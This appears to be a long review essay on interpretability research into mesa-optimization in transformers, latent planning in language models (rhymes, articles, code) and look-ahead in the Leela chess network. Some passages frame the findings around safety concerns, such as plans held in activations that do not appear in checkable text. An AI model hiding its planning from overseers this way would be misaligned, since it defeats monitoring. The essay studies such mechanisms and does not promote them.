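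A trained six-layer linear network was so structured that the researchers could describe each attention head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200 and lose almost no accuracy. But they found this short description hard to interpret as an optimizer, so they turned to probes. Both the next vector and the transformed query became easier to read from the activations in deeper layers and with longer contexts, as would happen if each layer improved the fit. These probe results are weaker evidence of an optimizer than the match in the single layer.

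Von Oswald and colleagues then tested ordinary transformers, with softmax attention, feed-forward blocks and one vector per position. As predicted, the first layer learned to copy the previous vector to the current position. The error of a seven-layer transformer and the error of seven steps of the theoretical procedure fell almost identically as the context grew. The researchers had tuned that procedure for accuracy, not to imitate the network.

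Two good methods can make similar errors, so the researchers also considered whether the network instead finds the earlier vectors most similar to the current one and averages what followed them. That method needs the sharp selection that softmax provides. But when they replaced any one softmax layer after the first with a linear layer trained to copy its outputs, performance barely changed, provided that the vectors were long enough. The averaging method also got worse as the vectors got longer, while least squares hardly did.

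### When training provably finds a gradient step

These experiments show what training produced in particular runs. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines when training must produce that result. It analyzes one layer of linear attention, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps from a specially chosen starting point. Each sequence again followed a hidden matrix, this time without noise and with nonzero entries only on the diagonal.

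Zheng and colleagues proved that, under a condition on the first vector of each sequence, training produces a layer that takes one gradient step on the squared error, starting from a zero matrix. The condition is that certain products of the vector's coordinates average zero. This holds, for example, if the coordinates are independent draws from the same distribution with mean zero and finite moments.

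Such an optimizer can still predict badly. If each sequence's first vector comes from a normal distribution, the layer's predictions average only a fifth of the true values, however long the context. Sequences that start with larger numbers need a smaller step, but the layer uses the same step size for every sequence. Sequences with large numbers produce the largest squared errors, so training leads to a step about five times too small for a typical sequence. One step size works for every sequence if each first vector has a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size, and the problem then disappears.

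Zheng and colleagues also studied data that don't meet the condition, using sequences that all begin with a vector of ones. They proved that training on these sequences does not lead the layer to do plain gradient descent on the squared error unless updates to the off-diagonal parameters are blocked. In simulation, those parameters became nonzero, and the layer seemed to do a modified gradient descent that first transforms the data. They expect something similar in general but have not proved it. So training can still produce a procedure related to gradient descent, but the details depend on the data, and the proofs cover only one linear layer.

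### Do large language models do this?

The claim about language models is older than either paper. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) pointed out the mathematical similarity between attention and gradient descent, and reported that learning from a prompt resembled fine-tuning (further training on the same examples) in several ways.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that a model trained on text may not simulate gradient descent just because some transformer can. One published construction of such a transformer requires matrices in which more than 99.99% of entries are zero, and they found nothing close to this in LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model. They also gave the model one to eight examples of a task, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and the most probable next tokens differed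 substantially between the two methods. Reordering the examples changed the prompted model's output, but it wouldn't change the result of gradient descent on the whole batch.

The ordering result rules out an exact match, but a network could still do a rough fit that is affected by the position and recency of the examples. Shen and colleagues also couldn't test every subset of parameters that might act as the small internal model, and they concluded that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis. Good performance can't settle the question either. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) compared GPT-4 and Claude 3 with standard regression methods on examples in the prompt, and still described the extent to which pretrained models implement gradient descent as a matter of debate.

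Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the context affects a transformer block's output exactly as a particular small change to the block's weights would, though the computer never calculates that change. They also showed that the successive changes, as the context grows, have the form of gradient descent, but they noted that any sequence of changes can be written that way. If a weight goes from 2 to 7, it has taken a gradient step of size 1 on the loss −5w. The description is therefore informative about the network only if the loss measures something like error on the task. Dherin and colleagues showed that it does for linear attention with suitable weights. For standard attention, they found that the changes resembled those of fine-tuning, but this evidence came from small transformers trained on regression. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit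 Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and leaves models trained on language for later work.

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) trained 12-layer transformers to infer a polynomial from examples, using coefficients between −1 and 1. It then tested them on coefficients from a wider range. The table shows the mean squared error for straight lines.

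| Method | Range ±1 | ±2 | ±3 | ±5 | ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Transformer trained without its final normalization | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Kernel regression with a polynomial kernel | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0023 |

Least squares remained exact throughout. At ±10, always answering zero would give an error of about 44, and the transformer did little better. The final normalization, which rescales the last vector before the network reads out its answer, caps the predictions, but removing it before training didn't help.

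Naim and colleagues also multiplied all the example outputs by the same factor. In the worked example, doubling the outputs to 4 and 8 doubles the attention layer's answer to 12, and the prediction after any number of gradient steps from zero would also double. The transformers' predictions grew much more slowly than the outputs. This is strong evidence that these networks had not learned a general fitting algorithm. The finding is compatible with the earlier results, because von Oswald and colleagues compared networks with gradient descent on data much like the training data. A network may approximate gradient descent on such data and do something else on other data.

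*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) treats similar failures as a sign of memorization. That seems too strong for Naim's models, which were nearly perfect on unseen lines with coefficients in the usual range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes the more moderate view that in-context learning is algorithmic but the training distribution shapes the algorithm.

### Fit to the context or effects on the world

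All of these optimizers compare settings of a small model by how well they fit the context, which is the second of the four kinds of computation in the first section. So do other optimizers that theorists have since described. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) concerns sorting examples into classes, and *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) concerns data from a mixture of hidden sources.

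Suppose the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) record hours of extra sessions at the clinic and the number of patients treated. The network predicts that three hours would treat six patients. A consequence-ranker needs such forecasts of what an action would do, but the optimization only selected the weight 2 to fit the record. The network does not try out different numbers of hours, and it has no score that makes six patients better than four. If the outputs were instead the number of names moved to an uncounted list, the network would fit them equally well and would not favor moving more.

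The mesa-objective also doesn't give the network a lasting goal. It has the same form for every sequence, but it depends only on the data in the current context. For each new sequence, the network fits a new matrix and carries nothing over from the old one.

The optimizer can still go wrong outside training, in a harmless version of the red-door problem. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained transformers regression examples as a flat list, with each input followed by its output. The networks had learned to pair every vector with the next one. From the list 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, they would form the right pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), but also (2, 2) and (4, 3), which join one example's output to the next input. The least-squares weight for all four pairs is 26/25, so the prediction for 3 would be about 3.1 instead of 6. The optimizer would still be minimizing the error it had learned to minimize,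 but that error would include the wrong pairs. In the experiments, the networks' predictions got worse for a while as they saw more examples, then improved. Putting a specially trained separator token after each example helped considerably.

It is less clear whether this counts as search in the 2019 sense. A single gradient step from zero is a weighted sum and compares no alternatives. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) describes a trained transformer that computes the exact least-squares answer with a formula, though it was trained to output that answer. A deep network that improves its fit layer by layer is closer to an optimizer, but it also follows a single path, so Demski would probably call it control. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the rival account of in-context learning, in which a model infers which hidden process produced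 its examples. The two accounts can imply the same answer on the synthetic sequences, because with the right penalty on large weights the least-squares matrix is also the most probable one.

Even so, the experiments answer one objection to learned optimization by showing that gradient descent can build a procedure that reduces an internal error when the only training signal is prediction. The experiments used small networks, data that made memorization useless, and a problem that can be solved gradually, with each step improving the answer. Choosing among plans may not divide into such steps. In models trained on text, nobody has yet identified a fitting procedure like the one in the single linear layer, let alone one that ranks actions.

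## Do language models plan the text they are about to write?

The clearest evidence that language models look ahead concerns individual words. Some models represent a word several tokens before they write it, and a few choose the words in between to fit it. Safety researchers care about this because a plan that exists only in a model's activations would not appear in the text people can check.

Experiments provide evidence that many models represent a later word in a way that helps cause them to write it. The evidence that they adjust the earlier words to suit it is more limited. The experiments don't show a model scoring several possible futures and choosing the best, and the futures they deal with are continuations of a text, not events in the world.

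### The starving rabbit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it had written this line one word at a time and looked for a rhyme only at the end. It might instead have chosen "rabbit" before it started and written the line to end on that word.

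The researchers worked with features, which are patterns that a separate network learns to pick out of a model's activations. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as rabbits or words that rhyme with "it". They traced how features activated one another to produce the word "rabbit". The important features were active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the rhyme sound turned on features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these later raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line. The rabbit features also turned on features that are usually active before phrases such as "like a", which helps explain why the line contains a comparison.

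To check the trace, the researchers changed the features themselves. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with the end. They also injected features for words that didn't rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line on the injected word, either "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. The researchers tried the change at different tokens, and it worked only at the line break.

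For the carrot couplet, this is strong evidence that the model represented the last word early and that the representation shaped the words leading up to it. It is weaker evidence about how often models plan. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the model had not planned the others or their method had missed the features. Injecting a word tests how a model uses a plan, but doesn't measure how often it forms one. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence comes from a few examples in one proprietary model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Anthropic had also trained Haiku further after its next-token training, so the result doesn't show which stage produced the planning.

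A good rhyme alone doesn't show planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and it replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for features that pointed to a later word and that, when suppressed, changed the next word, changed at least one word in between, and kept the later word from appearing. They found none. One group of features responded to the sounds in "grab it" and another to words about compulsion, such as "must", and the features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word. The model seems to have improvised a line that happened to suit its ending.

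### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides latent planning into forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or idea causes the model to write it more than one token later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit.

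Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later, the model was planning forward. It was planning backward only if the representation also helped cause the word "is", which is unlikely because a model can predict "is" without knowing which city is the capital. Pre-caching can therefore produce forward planning without backward planning.

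Backward planning is closer to what worries safety researchers, because a goal later in the text changes what the model does now, though that goal can be just a noun.

### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". A model can't reliably choose the article without some information about the noun.

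Next-token training directly rewards looking ahead here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would finish the sentence with "accountant" 70% of the time, "bookkeeper" 20% and "auditor" 10%. An accurate predictor gives "an" a probability of 80%, the combined probability of "accountant" and "auditor". A model can therefore learn to look ahead purely because it improves its next prediction.

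The researchers tested Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models, on 458 of these sentences. The correct word was "a" in 353 and "an" in 105, so they scored the two groups separately, because a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. Every model got more than 80% of the "a" sentences right. On the "an" sentences, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always failed, those with 4 and 8 billion did progressively better, and the 14 billion parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

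In a similar test, a model reads that there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, and has to continue "Now there". The correct continuation is "is 1", but small models usually wrote "are" and then the correct number, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but didn't use the result early enough to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to study how the larger models selected the next word. A transcoder is an extra network that reproduces the output of one feed-forward part of the model, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and fed into features that raise the probability of "an".

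The researchers then switched the planning features off in sentences the models had got right, and multiplied them by five in sentences the models had got wrong. Switching them off made "an" less likely where it was correct. Multiplying them made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that these models had an incomplete version of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which models favor by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

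The accountant features might raise the probability of "an" directly, without planning, because "an" and "accountant" often occur together. To test this, the researchers froze every other feature so that only the direct effect remained. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must have passed through other features, such as those for producing an article. The model might instead store "an accountant" as a single unit. That could be true of some nouns, but it is less plausible for "is 1 dog".

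The mechanism didn't carry over well to other agreement tasks. In Spanish, where the model must choose between "el" and "la", no model got more than 60% of the "la" sentences right, and the researchers found few planning features. In Chinese, a noun often needs a particular measure word before it, much as English speakers say "a loaf of bread". When the researchers swapped in the planning features for a different noun, the smallest model produced that noun's measure word in about 20% of cases, and larger models did so in at most 52%. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models pick up planning piece by piece, for tasks common enough to matter for the training score. On this account, a model has many separate ways of planning for particular tasks rather than one general planner.

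All of these models had been further trained to follow instructions, so Hanna and Ameisen repeated the article and verb tests on the base versions, which had been trained only to predict the next token. The base models were slightly better at "a" and "an", and got more of the "an" sentences right at every size from 1.7 billion parameters up. They were much worse at "is" and "are". Only the instruction-trained models eventually did well on "is", although the base models also gave the correct number. Hanna and Ameisen think this is because the article task resembles ordinary text, while instruction training concentrates on arithmetic.

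This is good evidence that training on prediction can teach a model to choose an article to suit a later noun. But the researchers checked only the base models' answers, not the features behind them, and didn't test those models on couplets.

### What happened with couplets

An article comes one word before its noun, while a rhyme can shape a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, then had each model they tested write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if pairs that share only a vowel sound are counted, such as "craze" and "page".

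The researchers traced how the larger models produced the rhyme. The models showed little sign of a plan when they started the second line. Near its end, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. This brought forward the rhyme sound stored there and raised the probability of words that fit. When the researchers boosted these features, the models rhymed more than two words early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

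They also tried to change the rhyme by suppressing the features for its sound and boosting features for a different one at the end of the first line. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a moderate rate given that they normally rhymed only about 60% of the time. So the models did plan ahead, at least for a sound. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, by more than random variation between samples would produce.

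Backward planning requires that the new words also lead toward the new rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the altered line, kept pushing the model toward the new rhyme, and compared how often the model produced it. The rates were about equal. Changing the plan had changed the words before the rhyme, but the changed words did not lead to it any better than the original ones.

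There was some evidence of planning over shorter distances. Features for a specific word, such as "night", were sometimes active a word or two before it, while the model was writing "in the". When the researchers boosted such features as models continued simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote words that led up to the boosted word. For example, a sentence about a girl who saw a cat became one in which she saw a cat "in the night", and boosting "dream" sometimes produced "recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of continuations were coherent, contained the boosted word and had adapted the words before it.

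Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan backward only after they have found easier ways to lower their loss. They also blame teacher forcing, as Bachmann and Nagarajan did for the path puzzle. In training, a model never has to recover from having written "a" instead of "an", as it does in use. When given the wrong article, the best models still wrote the planned noun in 30 to 40% of cases, making a grammatical mistake.

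### How another team found planning in smaller models

Maar and colleagues, working in parallel, concluded that implicit planning is universal and present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 base and instruction-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Their method needs no transcoder. They had Claude write 105 opening lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. To steer a model between two rhymes, such as "sick" and "pain", they averaged its activations at the end of the opening lines for each rhyme and took the difference. Adding this difference to the activations at a single token pushes the model from one rhyme to the other.

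Pushing the model toward a new rhyme at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the models normally rhymed, and the words in the middle also changed. For example, a push toward words like "light" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

They tested for backward planning differently from Hanna and Ameisen, by giving the model the second line alone, without its last word, and asking it to supply one. For "And stood for years, enduring every trick", the model saw only "And stood for years, enduring every". Without the first line, it should favor words that rhyme with "brick" only if the second line itself led toward them. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When a line had been written under a push toward a new rhyme, the models chose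 that rhyme about as often.

The two tests can give different results for the same line. Suppose "enduring every" raises the probability of a word like "trick" from 5% to 15%. Maar and colleagues would count that as backward planning, because their definition requires only that the earlier words make the goal more likely. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model was still being pushed toward the new rhyme, and that push might produce the rhyme 40% of the time whatever the line. The comparison could easily miss a small contribution from the line. Their models also still seemed to be using the first line, since without a push they finished the altered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

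The two teams also set different standards for the choice between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen required a model to write "an" unaided, which their smallest models never did. Maar and colleagues pushed models from one answer to another, for example from "eye" to "heart", and checked whether "an" became rarer and "a" more common. This happened in all 23 models, but a model can shift in the right direction and still usually get the article wrong.

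So the disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. Maar and colleagues found weaker planning in small models, and describe their findings as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's. They also found signs that the plan mostly acts late in the line. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, two attention heads, which are units that move information between tokens, accounted for 59 to 93% of the effect of the push in four couplets. These heads read the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affected the next word only near the end of the second line. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding of planning over short phrases.

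Instruction-trained models scored higher than base models on most of these measures. But the base models passed the same basic tests, so ordinary next-token training was apparently enough to produce a weak form of planning.

### Why a probe can't show planning

Many earlier studies of planning relied on probes. A probe may be able to read a later word from an earlier token even if the model has not planned that word. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, but writing that sequence takes no planning.

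Hanna and Ameisen applied the objection to *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), in which Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict properties of a model's response from its activations on the prompt. In their view, Dong and colleagues equated successful probing with planning. To test the claim, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They then used a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the prompt's last token. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, close to the original results.

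Then they replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the token had held the plan, the model should have written the other animal. It did so less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change. A probe could predict the animal from clues in the story without finding a plan. If the story mentions a pond, for example, a probe that detects ponds will do well at predicting ducks. The sentences also contained little that was specific to their animals. In "a small, curious fox", almost any animal could replace the fox.

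The result is strong evidence that a successful probe isn't enough to show that a model has a plan, but it doesn't rule out a plan in these stories. The replacement affected only one token, and a model could store its choice across several. The Llama model, which Dong and colleagues had also used, responded to the replacement more often than the others.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found an even clearer gap between the information probes can detect in a model and the information the model uses. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters on couplets. Probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes a few words later, and this advantage tended to grow with model size. But in ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

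Ma and Rui then ran causal interventions on pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", each followed by the start of a second line. While the model processed the first prompt, they replaced its activations at one token with those from the second prompt. If the model then completed the line with "appear" instead of "night", the activations at that token carried the information about the rhyme. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activations in all layers.

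| Model | Change at the last word of the first line (%) | Change at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 15 | 2 |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 37 | 1 |
| Llama-3, 1 billion | 59 | 2 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75 | 2 |

A high number for the last word is expected, because replacing everything the model computed at "fright" with what it computes at "fear" is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. It shows that the model takes its rhyme from that word, but not that it has chosen a word to rhyme with it. The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from elsewhere. Only Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters used rhyme information at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done. The other models took the rhyme directly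 from the rhyme word while writing, even when a probe could read the rhyme at the line break.

In the Gemma model, Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. Replacing only the information that these heads carried from the last word to the line break switched the rhyme 57% of the time. Replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer switched it 63% of the time. Both rates come from five pairs of prompts, and the rate for the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between models, since the Llama model is more than twice as large. Maar and colleagues had also found that intervening at the line break worked well only in this Gemma model and in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

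The differences between model families also help explain the disagreement about small models. Hanna and Ameisen studied only Qwen, whose smallest models responded least to a change even at the rhyme word. Maar and colleagues included small Gemma and Llama models, which responded much more.

But Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme, not whether the words before it changed to fit it. Their results identify where a model gets the sound for a later word, but they can't show backward planning. A model with nothing stored at the line break could still plan later in the line.

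### Planning in code

Writing a computer program gives a model more reason to plan than writing a couplet does, since one choice can commit the programmer to something several tokens later. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short Python problems that the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B solved correctly. They applied the criteria from the carrot couplet, under which suppressing a feature for a later token has to remove that token and also change the next token and the ones in between.

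In one problem, the model had to write a program that sorts a list of pairs by their second item. Python counts from zero, so the program has to refer to item 1. It needs a comma only to introduce the sorting rule, which contains the "1". A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write that comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program sorted by the wrong item.

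The researchers classified 13 of the 60 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised. They couldn't classify the other 36. In some cases, the later token already appeared in the prompt, so the model might have been copying it. In others, suppressing a feature made the model write nonsense, which could mean the researchers had removed a plan or merely damaged the model. The model planned on some tasks and improvised on similar ones, and it sometimes switched between the two within one program.

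The base version solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It failed, for example, on a problem about tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The right formula is n(n+1)(n+2)/6, which gives 10 for a pyramid of three layers. While writing, the base model had active features for the "2" in this formula and for a minus sign, which belongs to the wrong formula 1 + 2(n − 1). It wrote the wrong formula, which gives 5 for three layers. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the right one.

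Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training refines planning that the base model can already do. The conclusion seems reasonable, but the comparison favors the instruction-trained model because the researchers selected problems that it could solve. The planned problems may also have been harder in other ways. The study still gives good evidence that a 2-billion-parameter model can choose several tokens to fit a later one, even though the same model improvised its couplet.

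### Do models compare several futures?

The best evidence that language models compare possible futures comes from the minus sign and the "2", and from "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each pair, both possible continuations were active at the same time, and suppressing one led the model to use the other.

But a model could choose between two candidates without working out how either line would read. Each candidate would raise the probability of the words that usually lead to it, and the model would write toward whichever was more active. Every language model does something like this in its last step, when it converts scores for all the tokens in its vocabulary into probabilities. A search would have to predict where each continuation leads, score the predicted results and use those scores to choose. Hanna and Ameisen's account of separate learned habits fits the simpler mechanism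 better than it fits search.

A model that checked both tetrahedral formulas on a small case would find that 1 + 2(n − 1) gives 5 for three layers, reject it and write the other. Gemma's base model didn't do this. It may have had no evaluation step, or a bad one. The intervention doesn't show which, because the researchers suppressed a candidate, not a prediction of how well it would work.

A better experiment would leave the candidate words unchanged and alter the model's internal estimate of what would result from choosing one of them. For the carrot couplet, researchers could look for activity that represents how well a line ending in "rabbit" would read, lower it, and see whether the model switched to "habit" before it began the line. These studies did not include such a test. It would be difficult because researchers wouldn't know in advance what an internal estimate of a line's quality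 looks like, and a feature that seems to represent "this line reads well" might actually represent clichés.

Even a successful result would concern the quality of a line of verse. Code comes closest to the outside world, since a program does something when run. But the features in Nainani's study represented tokens such as "1" and "2", and the researchers, not the model, ran the programs to see whether they passed the tests. Similarly, if features for "uncounted list" became active before a model began its answer to the clinic's manager and shaped the opening sentence, that would be latent planning, but it wouldn't show that the predicted length of the waiting list had affected the choice.

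## Can a network learn to look ahead by imitating a planner?

A chess move has effects that anyone can check, such as a lost queen or a checkmate two moves later, so it is easier to test whether predicted effects determine a network's choice when it plays chess than when it writes a couplet. The best-studied chess network learned by imitating a search program. In difficult positions, its choice of move depends on its internal representation of moves it would make later. There is some evidence that it also compares alternative lines of play, but it often rejects winning moves that its earlier layers ranked first.

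### Learning to match a search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program whose neural network outputs a policy, which gives a probability to every legal move, and a prediction of who will win. In normal play, the program combines them in a Monte Carlo tree search. The search starts with moves with high policy probabilities, follows them into later positions, and returns most often to the moves with good predicted results. The program then plays the move it visited most.

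The policy learns from these visits. Suppose a search makes 400 visits, with 300 for a knight sacrifice, 80 for a rook move and 20 for a pawn move. If the policy gives the three moves probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its cost is

−0.75 log p₁ − 0.20 log p₂ − 0.05 log p₃

The policy is trained with the same loss as next-token prediction, except that the target is a spread of probabilities instead of one true token. The loss is lowest when the policy matches the search's proportions, and the policy is not rewarded for winning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a chess network that learned from searches run by an earlier model, so its own choices had no effect on its training data. This is imitation learning, but the demonstrator is unusual because it ranks moves by their consequences.

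The network's other output was trained to predict the results of finished games, and the two outputs share almost all their layers. Some of the look-ahead may therefore come from learning to predict who wins rather than from imitating the planner.

### Evidence that Leela looks ahead

Jenner and colleagues tested the policy alone, without tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Simple heuristics are enough for many positions, so the researchers looked for hard ones. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move, then removed those that a weaker Leela network could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500.

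In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the changed board. Doing this in a middle layer for the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the changed square and the square of the first move, the square with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average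 of 0.55.

One attention head often carried information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

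Other heads attend to the squares that a knight, bishop or rook could reach. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked these heads from computing what the moved piece could do from its later square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. A probe could predict where the later move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

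The interventions changed Leela's choice, which is strong evidence that the network uses information about the later move rather than just containing it. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. Their selection of puzzles also favored sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply captured the piece the player had just moved, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

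### Does it compare lines of play?

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. Probes could still detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. It had much less effect in other patterns of moves. The network reuses this head for the same function later in a line of play. A second head was more active in lines that did not end in checkmate. Leela therefore seems to have several specialized ways of looking ahead, much as language models seem to plan separately for each kind of text.

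Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. Interfering with the square of the later move in one sequence often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network scored each first move by what would follow it. Cruz cautions that the results are consistent with both planning and sophisticated pattern matching. For example, the network may have learned a single pattern that includes both a sacrifice on one square and an open line to another. Interfering with either square would then disrupt the pattern, even if the network had not worked through the moves in order.

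In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network mostly uses different features for different moves. The 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves overlapped by about 7% on average, and by under 2% when the network was confident. They call this parallel reasoning. It fits Mallen's argument that a transformer can evaluate several candidates at once if each has its own token position. Leela's design encourages this, because each move's final score depends on the vectors for just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

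Lin and colleagues studied a position in which White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 29%, behind a pawn capture at 36%. The researchers then took a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook and activated it on the square where the queen would land, as if the rook could recapture. The probability of the checkmating move fell to 9%. The network's choice thus depended on how it represented the opponent's possible reply.

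But in the same position, removing one of White's own pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the network's probability for the winning move to 92%. A program that tried each move and checked the result would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn. The network's score for a move therefore seems to combine many considerations, some irrelevant, and an immediate win does not automatically outweigh the others. This is only one position, but a larger study found similar failures in thousands.

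### Solutions that the last layers reject

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues and worked out which move it would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the right move ranked first at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

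The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. The later move's square was still important, the same attention head still carried information back from it, and a probe could identify the later move with up to 79% accuracy. The network usually favored the right move until its final feed-forward block overrode that preference.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safe play. In later layers, its preferred moves did more to protect its own king and reduce threats against it. When the researchers changed the activations in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random changes of the same size helped less. This is good evidence that the preference for safe play contributes to the failures. However, puzzles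 reward bold moves more than ordinary games do, and the change also made Leela fail 129 puzzles it had solved before.

The search that Leela learned from favored the right moves in the forgotten puzzles, so it doesn't seem to be the source of Leela's caution. When the researchers ran that search on these puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training score would have favored the solution if these positions had been in the training data. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's own prediction of who will win was also more favorable after the right move than after the move it chose, so a program that used the network to rate the position after each move would have preferred the right move to Leela's choice.

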